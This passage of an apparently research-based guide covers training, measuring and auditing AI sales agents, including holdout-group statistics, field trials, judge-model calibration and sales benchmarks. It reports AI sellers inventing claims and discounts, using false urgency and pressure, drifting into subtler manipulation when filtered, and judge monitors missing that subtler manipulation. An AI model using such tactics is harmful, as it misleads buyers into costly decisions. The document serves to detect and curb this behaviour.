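4. Build varied buyers. Include companies that the product doesn't suit, first-time buyers, and some who check claims against the list, and let all of them buy nothing. Run them on at least two different language models. This step has the least direct evidence, but the results changed with the audience in both El and Zou's experiment and the court cases.

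5. Remove false drafts before the buyers vote. In El and Zou's test, the judge flagged fewer than 4% of pitches, so this should cost few examples. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, a similar filter moved the model to a subtler form of manipulation, so the filter needs help from the next step.

6. Make the reward depend on the buyer's decision and subtract for harm. Charge for each false claim, not once per conversation, and add a charge for false beliefs that the messages leave behind. Wei and colleagues' penalty and Abdulhai and colleagues' reward both reduced deception substantially. Charging per claim is untested.

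7. Save and test a version every 20 steps or so. Use a judge model that played no part in training, have people read a sample, and include products outside the training data. The benefits of clean examples faded as training went on, so an early version may be the best one to keep. Choose the most persuasive version whose tactic rate is within the limit for each group of buyers.

8. Check every email before it leaves. A separate program should compare the claims with the list of facts, the price list and the call log. The model that wrote the email is a poor choice for this job, because persuasion training made the court models worse at spotting their own inventions.

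A seller that follows these steps should expect a less persuasive model than one trained on sales alone. In the court cases, the best combination with a penalty still improved persuasion by 31% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger one. It did not remove more than a quarter of the misaligned tactics, so the route-planning firm would need the check in step 8 even if the training went well.

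## Measuring how far the system moves buyers

Suppose the route-planning firm's trained model writes to 4,000 leads, and 200 of them sign a contract. The firm's sales dashboard will credit the model with all 200 contracts. Some of those companies would have signed without the emails, but the dashboard cannot show which.

### Why the firm needs a holdout group

A holdout group is a set of leads, chosen at random, that the system leaves alone. If the firm holds out 1,000 leads and 40 of them sign, about 4% of leads sign without the system. If the system works on another 4,000 leads and 200 of them sign, about 160 would have signed anyway at that rate. The system's uplift is one percentage point, or about 40 contracts.

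Comparisons that don't use random groups are easier to make but often wrong. Contracts may rise after the firm installs the model, but the cause may be a rival's price increase. Leads that answer the emails will sign more often than leads that ignore them, mostly because interested companies are more likely to answer. Random groups avoid both problems because a rival's prices affect both groups, and each contains about the same share of interested companies.

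Chance still matters. The typical error in the difference between two rates is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀)

where p₁ is the signing rate among the n₁ treated leads and p₀ the rate among the n₀ leads held out. Here it is 0.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 points, and the model may have achieved nothing. For an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 4% to 5%, the firm would need about 6,700 leads in each group, and it has 5,000 in all. It could count booked meetings instead, which are more common, but it would then learn only about meetings.

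The firm should put everyone at a company in the same group, because a manager may forward an email to the owner. It should count every lead in its assigned group, including those that never open a message. It also has to track how its salespeople spend their time. If the model handles 4,000 of 5,000 leads, salespeople have more time for the 1,000 in the holdout group, whose results then no longer show what would happen without the model.

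A holdout group shows how far the system moved buyers, but not whether they had good reasons to move. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion toward right and wrong answers separately. They paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a partner in a chat window argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 67.5% of questions, and people paid to persuade succeeded on 59.9%. When the answer was wrong, the model succeeded 45.7% of the time and the human persuaders 35.4%. A seller who counted only successes would prefer the model even when it argued for wrong answers, which cost the quiz takers who accepted them money.

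### Outreach emails and sales calls

*Benchmarking the Personalization Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) describes SDR-Arena, a test that provides the evidence closest to business outreach. It draws on about 115,000 emails that salespeople at a large technology company and a mid-sized healthcare firm wrote to potential customers, with a record of which emails led to a call. The researchers told eight AI systems who the seller and potential customer were and what the product was, gave them search results that predated the email, and asked each system what it would pitch. A judge model then scored how much of the real email's argument the pitch covered.

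If the systems had learned what wins a call, their pitches should resemble successful emails more than failed ones. The researchers compared the pitches with 200 successful and 200 failed emails from each firm. At the healthcare firm, all eight systems' pitches were more similar to the successful emails, by 1 to 15 points out of 100. At the technology company, seven of the eight systems' pitches were more similar to the failed emails, but none of the eight differences was statistically significant.

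The researchers conclude that the pitches were coherent but strategically shallow. The pitch may also have had little to do with who agreed to a call. For example, a manager whose contract with a rival ends next month may book one after a mediocre email. No buyer in the comparison received an AI-written pitch, so it cannot settle this. In a separate trial, 12 salespeople judged 48.2% of one system's pitch points good enough to use without rewriting, but this figure doesn't measure buyers' opinions.

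The same records help explain why vendors' advertised reply rates are weak evidence. Calls followed 14.6% of the technology company's outreach emails and 1.4% of the healthcare firm's, although people wrote both sets. A vendor whose customers resemble the technology company will have better figures whatever its software does.

The rate also depends on which emails are counted. The researchers began with 609,191 emails from the technology company and kept 90,809 after removing duplicates and messages that were not English sales outreach. If they had divided the 13,236 calls by the whole archive, the rate would have been 2.2%. A vendor can choose which emails to count and which customers to feature, and few buyers will know what it left out. A reply rate without a holdout group also doesn't show what would have happened without the system.

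A comparison without random assignment is only a little better. *Benchmarking the Personalization Capabilities of Large Language Models* also mentions an in-house study in which personalised emails got about seven times the click-through rate of templated ones. It calls the two groups of recipients "comparable" but doesn't mention random assignment. Salespeople may well write personal emails to the companies they already consider promising.

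In telephone sales, AI can find interested customers and leave the persuasion to people, much as Microsoft's qualification agent hands over its best leads. *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this arrangement at a telemarketing company. AI did the repetitive first stage of generating leads, and employees then tried to make the sale. With this help, employees answered customers' questions more creatively and sold more. The effect was much stronger for highly skilled employees, who wrote new scripts, while less skilled employees improved their scripts very little.

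On simple tasks, by contrast, novices tend to gain more from language models, according to *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of experiments. The employees also spent more of their time with serious customers, so the extra sales are not evidence that the AI itself changed anyone's mind.

### A chatbot in online retail

The evidence that AI conversations raise sales is stronger for consumers than for business buyers. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven randomised experiments at a large cross-border shopping platform. In one, 44,614 consumers who asked a pre-purchase question got either a chatbot or an automatic message that no customer service was available. Sales per consumer were 16.3% higher with the chatbot (95% interval about 5% to 28%). More people bought, but buyers spent no more on average.

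The comparison group matters a lot here because some of the people who were refused help may have left in annoyance. Fang and colleagues therefore also compared the chatbot with human agents, and it did about as well as they did. A chatbot that could pass customers to a human sold 11.5% more than humans alone, though the evidence for that difference is weaker (p < 0.1). A route-planning firm that already answers questions promptly should expect something closer to these results than to 16.3%.

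Customers in the chatbot group did not return more purchases over the following year, and their reviews were, if anything, slightly better. This is somewhat reassuring about manipulation, but the platform did not share the conversations, so outsiders cannot count the false claims. Return rates also don't reflect buyers who never discover that a claim was false, or who don't think a small purchase is worth sending back.

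Newer and less active consumers responded most across the platform's AI tools. They may have had the most to learn or been the easiest to persuade, and it is impossible to tell which from sales figures alone. Two of the researchers consulted for the platform during the project, and a third worked there.

The experiment's results apply best to business sales when buyers have simple questions. An operations manager who asks late in the evening whether the software works with an older tracker may buy because they got an answer. But the average buyer in this experiment spent $27, needed nobody's approval and signed no contract.

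### The Javo trial

The Javo trial is larger and more recent, and it measured conduct as well as sales. From May to September 2026, Tannenbaum randomly assigned each of the 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, Javo or a rival agent built on GPT-5.2. On 20 of the 100 sites, visitors could also be assigned to the usual human chat staff. Both agents had the same chat window, product data, tools and filter for prices and policies, and both disclosed that they were AI. Only about 8% of the visitors who were offered an agent wrote to it.

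| Javo compared with | Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1% to +14.9% |
| No agent | Conversion (an order, booking, enrolment or qualified lead) | +8.0% | +4.1% to +11.9% |
| Rival agent | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2% to +22.6% |
| Rival agent | Conversion among visitors who used the chat | +21.6% | +16.9% to +26.3% |
| Human chat staff | Conversion among visitors who used the chat | +0.5% | −5.0% to +6.0% |

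Customers rated Javo 4.42 out of 5 and the human staff 4.43. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

Auditors checked 2,000 conversations from each agent without knowing which agent had produced them. Javo did better on every measure in the audit and had fewer returns and complaints.

| Measure | Javo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's messages with an unsupported claim | 0.15% | 0.56% (rival agent) |
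| Agent's messages with a pressure tactic | 0.01% | 0.05% (rival agent) |
| Offers the site had not authorised | 0 | 3 (rival agent) |
| Orders returned | 4.0% | 4.1% (no agent) |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | 0.20 (no agent) |

These rates are low, but the 0.01% rate for pressure represents only about one message. Conversations with Javo had a median of eight messages, so the auditors read roughly 8,000 messages from Javo. "Pressure" here covers false scarcity, false urgency and invented social proof. The auditors also had a label for pressure after a refusal, but the results table gives no rate for it. Over Javo's 452,000 conversations, a rate of 0.15% still adds up to about 2,700 unsupported claims.

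#### What the limits did

Javo scored slightly higher at selling and much lower on following shop policy when it was trained without the examples of limits. The base model's scores provide a baseline for judging the size of both changes.

| Version | Selling score (out of 10) | Success on policy test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before sales training | 5.73 | 65% |
| Full training without examples of limits | 7.13 | 58% |
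| Full training | 7.01 | 73% |

The gain in selling is smaller than the margin of error on Javo's score. The version without limits follows policy less well than the base model did before any sales training.

A very small experiment suggests that a sales instruction can have a similar effect. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested GPT-5-nano on five invented product choices, once as a general assistant and once as a salesperson. The model proposed a concrete next step in all five cases as a salesperson, compared with two as an assistant. It also offered to do things it couldn't do, such as hold a venue, in four cases as a salesperson and two as an assistant. It clearly chose the right product in three cases under each instruction.

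#### Whether the figures fit together

If Javo earned 10.0% more than no agent and 16.9% more than its rival, then the rival, a leading general-purpose model with accurate product data, would have reduced revenue by about 6% compared with no agent (1.100/1.169 = 0.94). This is a surprising result, and Tannenbaum does not discuss it. It is possible, since a bad chatbot can put customers off, but the intervals are also wide enough for the true effect to be close to zero.

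The 16.9% is also hard to reconcile with the 21.6%. Visitors who never used the chat had the same experience with either agent, so the whole difference has to come from the 8% who used it. If chat users spent similar amounts per order with each agent, they would have to account for 16.9/21.6, or 78%, of the rival group's revenue. When planning the trial, Tannenbaum assumed that 2.2% of all visitors and 8% of chat users would buy. On those assumptions, chat users would make up about 29% of buyers and the gain would be about 6%. Tannenbaum had forecast a gain of 1% to 4%. Much larger orders through Javo could explain the gap, but the published results don't give order sizes.

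The comparison with human staff has a smaller inconsistency. It tests for non-inferiority, meaning that Javo is not worse by more than a set margin. The plan sets that margin at 10%, but the abstract and results use 7%. Javo passes with either margin because the lowest plausible value is −5.0%, but the list of changes to the plan doesn't mention the new margin.

These problems would matter less if somebody else had checked the data. Tannenbaum, whose company sells Javo, does not claim to have had an independent statistical review, study registration or outside ethics approval. Many of the sites came through Tannenbaum's network of clients and agencies. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* calls this the "independent Javo field study", but the paper and the study come from the same author and company.

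Only three of the sites were business-to-business (B2B). They sold logistics services such as freight and cold storage and counted leads rather than revenue, so the revenue figures include no B2B sales. A B2B seller can most safely conclude that an agent with firm limits can probably sell about as well as ordinary chat staff without an obvious rise in returns or complaints. Measuring the exact size of the gain would require a second trial.

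### AI against expert persuaders

Firms could hire better persuaders than ordinary chat staff. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people chosen for their skill, including 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. Participants rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader by text and rated the policy again. The debaters had chosen the policies, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

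The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05).

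Training on buyers' reactions could therefore teach a sales model to put more claims in its messages. Capping message length might limit this and would make the messages easier to check, though it would probably mean fewer sales.

AI also did better than the canvassers when money was involved. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, participants gave 21.3p more after talking to the AI and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser.

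Business buyers differ from these participants. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the opinion studies, whereas a manager can end the chat. They warn that experienced salespeople may do better than the persuaders they tested, and that existing relationships may matter. A supplier the manager has known for ten years has an advantage over a stranger in a chat.

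The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of about ten months. In politics this limits the harm from one conversation, but in business sales the manager may sign a three-year contract in the first month, and the company would keep paying long after he had changed his mind.

### Whether tailoring adds much

Sellers often claim that AI works because it writes to each buyer individually. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to a person's psychological traits were more persuasive than unmatched ones. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that training and prompting methods affected persuasiveness more than personalisation did.

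The difference in format may explain part of the disagreement. An advert is the same for everyone unless somebody tailors it. In a conversation, the model already responds to what the person writes, so a profile supplied in advance has less to add. The studies also covered different subjects. Matz and colleagues included consumer products, while Hackenburg and colleagues studied political issues.

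The largest commercial test, another of Fang and colleagues' experiments, falls between the two. In it, 13.7 million consumers received marketing messages on their phones. The control group got about 2,000 different messages written by staff. In the other group, about 40% got AI-written messages, in nearly 2.7 million versions. The share who bought rose by 3.0%, or about five extra buyers per 100,000 people. The effect on total sales was too small to detect. The experiment changed both who wrote the messages and how many versions there were, so the small gain in buyers may not come from tailoring.

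None of these experiments tested what B2B salespeople usually mean by personalisation. In SDR-Arena's emails, the most common methods were mentioning the customer's industry, the recipient's role or something the recipient had done, such as attending a webinar. An email that names the logistics company's tracker model is useful because it answers a question the manager has. Evidence about personality profiles is not evidence for or against such emails. A seller could easily test them by sending half its leads the same email without the tracker detail.

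### When the buyer is also software

More business buyers now ask an AI before they speak to a seller. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that in an April 2026 survey by the software review site G2, 51% of more than 1,000 business software buyers said they start their research with a chatbot, up from 29% a year earlier. A sales agent may therefore be writing partly for the chatbots that buyers use.

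AI buyers respond differently from people to some sales tactics. *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article by Sabbah and Acar (2026), reports tests of eight common promotional methods on four AI models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models as they influence people. Scarcity cues and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects. An invented customer rating may therefore work very well on an AI buyer even if an invented deadline fails.

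Changes in an AI buyer's choices are also easier to measure, because a researcher can run the same buyer again, while a seller needs a holdout group to estimate the effect on human buyers. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a test in which a model chose among eight products in 200 trials, with their positions on the page shuffled each time. A second model, playing a seller, then rewrote one product's description without inventing features, and the researchers repeated the 200 trials. Any change beyond chance must come from the new wording.

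When both sides use AI, the side with the better model tends to get better prices. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Some employees had a stronger model than others without knowing it. The stronger model sold the same item for $3.64 more on average and paid $2.45 less when it bought, according to Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*. It sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bicycle for $38.

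An agent's instructions also matter. *Agentic Interactions* compared people who negotiated for themselves with people who wrote instructions for an agent. Delegation did not make the results more equal, and they often depended more on who had written the instructions than on the information or code the agents shared. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites earlier simulations in which AI buyers overspent and made unreasonable deals. A company of 40 people with a cheap agent and two lines of instructions could therefore be at a disadvantage.

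All of this evidence comes from consumer goods or small personal sales. According to Tannenbaum, *AI-to-AI Selling* (Winter, Habel and Zacharias, 2026) studies sellers who know that their counterpart is another automated agent. This situation will matter more for business sales if purchasing departments begin to delegate whole negotiations to such agents.

### What is known for each component

The table gives the best evidence on sales for each part of the system, including trials from earlier sections.

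| Component | Best evidence that it changes sales | Evidence from business buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Lead score | SalesLoop brought 4.7% and 8.7% more car orders than a ranker without retraining | At one software company, high scorers converted more often, but nobody assigned calls at random |
| Next-best-action system | Text-message offers to mobile customers worked better with fewer, chosen recipients | Price recommendations raised a metals retailer's profit by about 11%, in one small trial |
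| AI that finds leads for salespeople | More sales in Jia and colleagues' telemarketing trial, mainly for skilled staff | No trial |
| AI-written outreach | 3.0% more buyers in Fang and colleagues' phone messages, with no detectable change in sales | SDR-Arena compared pitches with past emails, but sent no AI-written ones to buyers |
| AI sales conversation | Sales up 16.3% against no service in Fang and colleagues' trial; revenue up 10.0% against no agent in Tannenbaum's | Three logistics sites, which counted leads and are too few for a separate answer |
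| AI seller with an AI buyer | The stronger model got better prices in Anthropic's experiment | No trial |

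## Auditing the records and the messages

An auditor has to examine how the seller built and rewarded the system, and then what the system writes, to find out whether it wins contracts by informing buyers or by misleading them. The auditor can be an outside firm or an internal team, as long as nobody on the team earns money from sales.

### Documents and access

At the route-planning firm, the auditor would start by asking for eight things.

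| Record | What to ask for | What would raise concern |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Every version of the formula, with dates, reasons and names | Someone raised the limit on tactics from 2% to 4% just before the end of a quarter |
| Features | Every field that the software can read, including free text | Late payments or the price a buyer expects influence discounts |
| Action list | Each permitted action and its conditions | The software can mention the end of a discount without checking the price list |
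| Prompts | The full instructions, including old versions | "Mention the installation charge only if the buyer asks" |
| Training pairs | A random sample of preferred and rejected messages | The preferred messages contain more false claims |
| Bonuses | What earns salespeople and their managers extra money | Staff earn a bonus for each booked meeting and can edit the model's emails |
| Message logs | Every message to every lead, from software or staff, and every blocked draft | The log holds fewer emails than the email provider delivered |
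| Publication rights | The contract between the seller and the auditor | The seller can veto findings or choose the sample |

The training pairs deserve the most time, because they show what the model learned to prefer. Tannenbaum trained Javo on 190,000 pairs, each marking as preferred the message that came just before progress in the sale, whether or not it was true. Javo's output filter checked only prices, discounts and policy statements, so it would miss a false claim about what a product can do.

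An auditor could pick 500 such pairs at random and count how many of the preferred messages and how many of the rejected ones contain a false claim. If the counts are 30 and 15, the training has probably rewarded false claims, even if nobody intended it.

Blocked drafts are useful for a similar reason. If the firm's filter stops 400 false deadlines a month, buyers never see them, but the reward is still pushing the model to write them. The filter may not recognise the next false claim.

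The auditor also needs a fixed version of the model to test. Tannenbaum froze Javo a week before its trial began. A seller that retrains its model every month should keep a copy of each version, or the auditor may test a model that no longer writes the emails.

The audit should cover bonuses because they can give staff a reason to undo the software's limits. One bank that paid its loan officers by volume had more defaults, and no AI was involved. If salespeople can add a line to each email, the auditor should compare the model's draft with the version the buyer received.

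A fair publication agreement would let the seller remove customers' names and trade secrets, but not a tactic rate or a failed test. The auditor should be free to disclose that the seller removed something. The test scripts are also worth publishing. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations by chatbots and found three ways the software could fail silently, none of which the original paper's description ruled out.

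### Checking every claim

Suppose the firm's model writes to the logistics company: "Our software works with your older trackers, most customers cut fuel costs by 12%, and you can cancel at any time." The auditor splits the sentence into three claims and checks them against the compatibility list, the customers' fuel data and the contract, respectively. The auditor then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. If the firm has fuel data from only 9 of its 60 customers, the fuel claim is unsupported, even if all nine saved 12%. The contract is easy to forget, because the people who maintain the product facts may never have read its cancellation clause.

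False claims can also appear to favour the buyer. In *Sell More, Play Less*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that sales agents occasionally invented discounts, despite explicit instructions to follow the product information. The auditor should compare the offers in the messages with the invoices to see whether the firm honoured any invented discounts, and so lost some money, or charged the full price and misled the buyer.

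The error rate can differ greatly depending on whether an audit counts messages or conversations. If 1% of messages contain a false claim and the errors are independent, about 8% of conversations with eight messages contain at least one. The auditor should report both rates, because a seller will prefer to quote the 1% but the buyer experiences the whole conversation.

### Coding the tactics

To audit tactics, the auditor needs a written rubric, such as the eight definitions given earlier, with examples of messages that fall just short of each definition. A rubric that only covers persuasion in general is useless. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 everyday conversations with five language models and looked for 40 persuasive techniques. They found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, although nobody had told the models to persuade. The most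 common technique, an appeal to logic, appeared in 68.9% of replies.

At least two people should code the same messages separately, without knowing which ones led to a sale. In Poungpeth and colleagues' study, two experts coded 53 replies. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.85 when every decision counted equally but 0.60 when every technique counted equally. The gap suggests that they agreed less about rare techniques, which matter most in a sales audit.

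Software can do some of this auditing. *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* (Deol, Contro and Brandão, 2025) tested detectors of unsolicited product pitches. A language model generated 630 conversations in which a chatbot recommended a product on request, recommended one without being asked, or recommended nothing. GPT-4 sorted 65.4% of them correctly from definitions alone and 86.4% when it also had one example of each type. A much smaller model of about 400 megabytes sorted 78.6% correctly.

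An unsolicited pitch is normal in a sales email, so these detectors are more useful where a buyer expects neutral help. For example, they could check the messages dispatchers see in their route-planning software when deliveries run late. The small model might run on the customer's own computers, so the customer would not need the seller's permission. But Deol and colleagues tested it only on conversations written for the purpose, and real pitches may be harder to recognise.

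### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

People cannot read 100,000 emails, so the auditor will probably use a judge model, and its mistakes can badly distort the tactic rate. Suppose the judge flags 3% of messages. It catches 80% of the manipulative ones (its sensitivity) and clears 98% of the clean ones (its specificity). The flags then come from two sources:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

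Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. In 10,000 messages, the numbers would look like this:

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 103 | 25 | 128 |
| Clean | 197 | 9,675 | 9,872 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only about a third of the flags are correct. The judge wrongly flags only a small share of clean messages, but there are so many of them that the false alarms outnumber the real cases.

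*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's two error rates from a calibration sample that both people and the judge label. Sensitivity is the share of human-labeled manipulative messages that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of human-labeled clean messages that it clears. Published evaluations seldom report the result's uncertainty, which is large here. If people label 500 messages as clean and the judge flags 10 of them, its real false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 1.1% and 3.6%. The corrected tactic rate could then be between zero and 2.4%. With 5,000 clean messages and 100 false alarms, the range for the corrected tactic rate narrows to about 0.7% to 1.7%.

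Sensitivity is harder to estimate because a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about 13 manipulative ones. It is more efficient to have people code random samples of the flagged and the cleared messages separately. If they find manipulation in 34% of the flagged messages and 0.26% of the cleared ones, the true rate is

0.03 × 34% + 0.97 × 0.26% ≈ 1.3%

The auditor must weight the samples in this way. Someone who pooled 300 flagged and 1,000 cleared messages without weighting them would find about 106 manipulative ones, 103 of them flagged, and would conclude that the judge catches 97% of manipulation instead of 80%.

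The choice of test messages can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that 92.8% of their judge's flags were right on clear examples, but only 69.9% were right on harder messages, most of which an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts who reviewed a few of the hard cases agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance would produce (an alpha of 0.15, where 0 is chance), and they agreed with ordinary raters no more than chance would produce. When experts and raters disagree this much, the definitions probably need work as well as the judge. Neither percentage would apply to a seller's archive, because the share of flags that are right falls as manipulation becomes rarer.

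An auditor who compares two versions of a sales model should calibrate the judge separately on each. Suppose the judge flags 3% of messages from both versions and wrongly flags 2% of honest messages, but catches only 40% of the new version's manipulative messages because they are subtler. The new version's true rate of manipulation is then (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.40 − 0.02), or 2.6%, twice that of the old one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that, in a test on biology questions, several correction methods indicated the wrong direction for a comparison with high confidence. It recommends publishing the judge's error rates, the size of the calibration sample and an explanation of what any confidence interval covers.

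### Tactic rates and their effects

Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India provide evidence that how often a model uses a tactic is a poor guide to the tactic's effect on people. Each person gave an opinion on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. They then either read one-sided information cards or chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five rounds before giving their opinion again.

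In both chat groups, the model had a hidden goal of moving people towards one option. It had instructions to use manipulative tactics in the first group, and not to deceive people or invent misinformation in the second. A judge model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, social pressure and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of the model's replies in the first group and 8.8% in the second.

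The effects differed much less. The table shows the share of people who switched sides after initially disagreeing with the model or the cards, out of all who initially disagreed.

| Subject | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The difference between the two versions of the model was not statistically significant for policy or investment. It was significant for supplements, though the judge did not count tactics in those conversations. In the investment task, people could also put a small bonus into the fund mix they had chosen, and 62% did so after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 60% for the other model and 52% for the cards.

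People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mostly with people who were already resisting.

The results also varied between subjects and countries, and none of the tasks was a business purchase. The safest reading for the route-planning firm is that halving the tactic rate would improve its conduct but might barely change how many buyers it sways. The firm would have to follow real buyers to measure that effect.

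### Changing one fact about the buyer

A paired-buyer test shows whether a system treats vulnerable buyers differently. The auditor writes an enquiry from an invented haulier, then makes a copy with one fact changed. The copy might give the company 400 people instead of 40, describe the purchase as its first of this kind of software instead of its third, or have the manager add that the company is struggling to pay its drivers this month. A model can answer the same email differently each time, so the auditor sends each version perhaps 50 times, in several wordings.

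The auditor then compares the replies on price, discount, recommended contract length, charges mentioned and tactics used. A simpler explanation for a first-time buyer is harmless. But if the model mentioned the installation charge in 46 of 50 replies to the experienced buyer and only 31 of 50 to the first-time buyer, that would be a serious finding. The gap would be 30 percentage points, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 8.

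A single fact about a person can change a model's advice considerably. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) asked language models to recommend universities to people of different economic classes. The universities that the model Mistral recommended to people described as low-class had a reputation score 41% lower than those it recommended to people described as high-class. A sales system with a similar bias might never mention the seller's best plan to a small company.

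Another paired test keeps the buyer the same and changes the message. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, uses it to check whether commission influences an AI travel agent, since some hotels and airlines pay more than others. A simulated traveller considers the same trip twice. On one occasion the traveller reads a message from an agent with instructions to maximise commission, and on the other a plain template with the price, the commission rate and any extras. A language model rates how the message makes the trip seem, and a fixed rule accepts the trip if

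value − price + message effect ≥ the traveller's threshold

where the message effect is

budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

and cannot exceed 5% of the budget in either direction.

Across 143 pairs, the agent's message turned a refusal into an acceptance 12 times and did the reverse once. That is a net gain of 11 acceptances, or 7.69 percentage points (p = 0.003). With a different language model as the traveller, the gain was 3.50 points, too small to rule out chance. A larger sample of 270 pairs gave a gain of 2.96 points (p = 0.008).

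Liu reports 7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired sessions and presents this as a sentence for a compliance report, which overstates the evidence. Liu tested only trips that the traveller was close to accepting or refusing, and the weights in the rule are assumptions. In more than half of its messages, the agent hedged or declined to recommend anything, which fails Liu's own quality check. The template is also far drier than any sales message, so part of the increase may come from friendly prose rather than commission.

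The design is still useful with a better comparison. An auditor could ask the firm's model to recommend either the basic or the premium plan, once with its normal instructions and once with instructions to serve the buyer. The difference would show the effect of the sales instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a short request for a comparison table stopped all 12 models it tested from favoring sponsored products, except when the sponsored product was harmful. An auditor could easily add the same request to this test. If the table changes the model's recommendation, the buyer was probably responding to the prose rather than the product.

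### Long conversations with difficult buyers

Some tactics appear only after the buyer has said no several times. SalesLLM, a benchmark by Su and colleagues, has 1,805 scenarios in Chinese and English. In each, an agent tries to sell consumer goods or financial services to a simulated customer for up to 20 rounds. The customers range from easy to adversarial. The score gives equal weight to the customer's intent to buy at the end and a judge's view of how far the agent advanced the sale. The automated scores agreed well with human ratings (a correlation of 0.86).

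Su and colleagues tested 15 models with two simulated customers. One was GPT-4o, and the other was CustomerLM, a small model they had trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations. The models' scores with the two customers correlated at 0.57 in Chinese but only 0.24 in English. In English, Doubao-1.5-pro came second with GPT-4o as the customer and eleventh with CustomerLM. The English correlation is uncertain because it is based on only 15 models, but an auditor who used a single simulated customer could easily pick the wrong model.

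The customers also reacted differently to pressure. In one conversation, CustomerLM politely asked for time to think. The agent responded with a limited-time discount, social proof and a warning about scarcity, and CustomerLM firmly refused. GPT-4o tended to stay polite under such pressure, so a test with GPT-4o alone would not have shown that these tactics can drive a customer away.

Teja, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *SmartSalesBench*, ran 13,680 simulated sales of Samsung phones to 12 resistant buyers, including a loyal Apple customer and someone worried about privacy. A business owner who feared losing working time was the hardest to convert and accounted for all five of the lowest conversion rates, from 16.8% to 21.7%. The owner was buying a single phone, so this is weak evidence about business purchasing. The published figures should also be read with care, because the share of turns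 in which the simulated buyer slipped out of its role is, for one model, 0.34% in one table and 13.39% in another.

Both benchmarks reward selling and neither subtracts points for dishonesty, so an agent could improve its SalesLLM score by inventing a discount. The problem is even clearer in *SmartSalesBench*, where a buyer named Rahul has a hard limit of 15,000 rupees and the cheapest phone costs 17,999. Four of the five agents can offer discounts of at most 2,500, so they should tell him that he can't afford a phone. But Rahul apparently bought from each of these agents at least a fifth of the time, since the five lowest conversion rates all belong to the business owner. A trade-in might explain some of the sales, but Teja and colleagues count every one as a success.

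An auditor should count such a sale as a failure. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (Tannenbaum, 2026) lists five requirements for a good sales reply, and one is to name the option that fits best, "including no purchase if none fits". To test this, the auditor could invent 60 hauliers that should not buy, such as companies with incompatible trackers or only two vans, and 60 that should. If the agent never advises any of the unsuitable companies against buying, it probably gives such companies that advice less than 5% of the time. The test needs the suitable companies because an agent that turned everyone away would otherwise pass.

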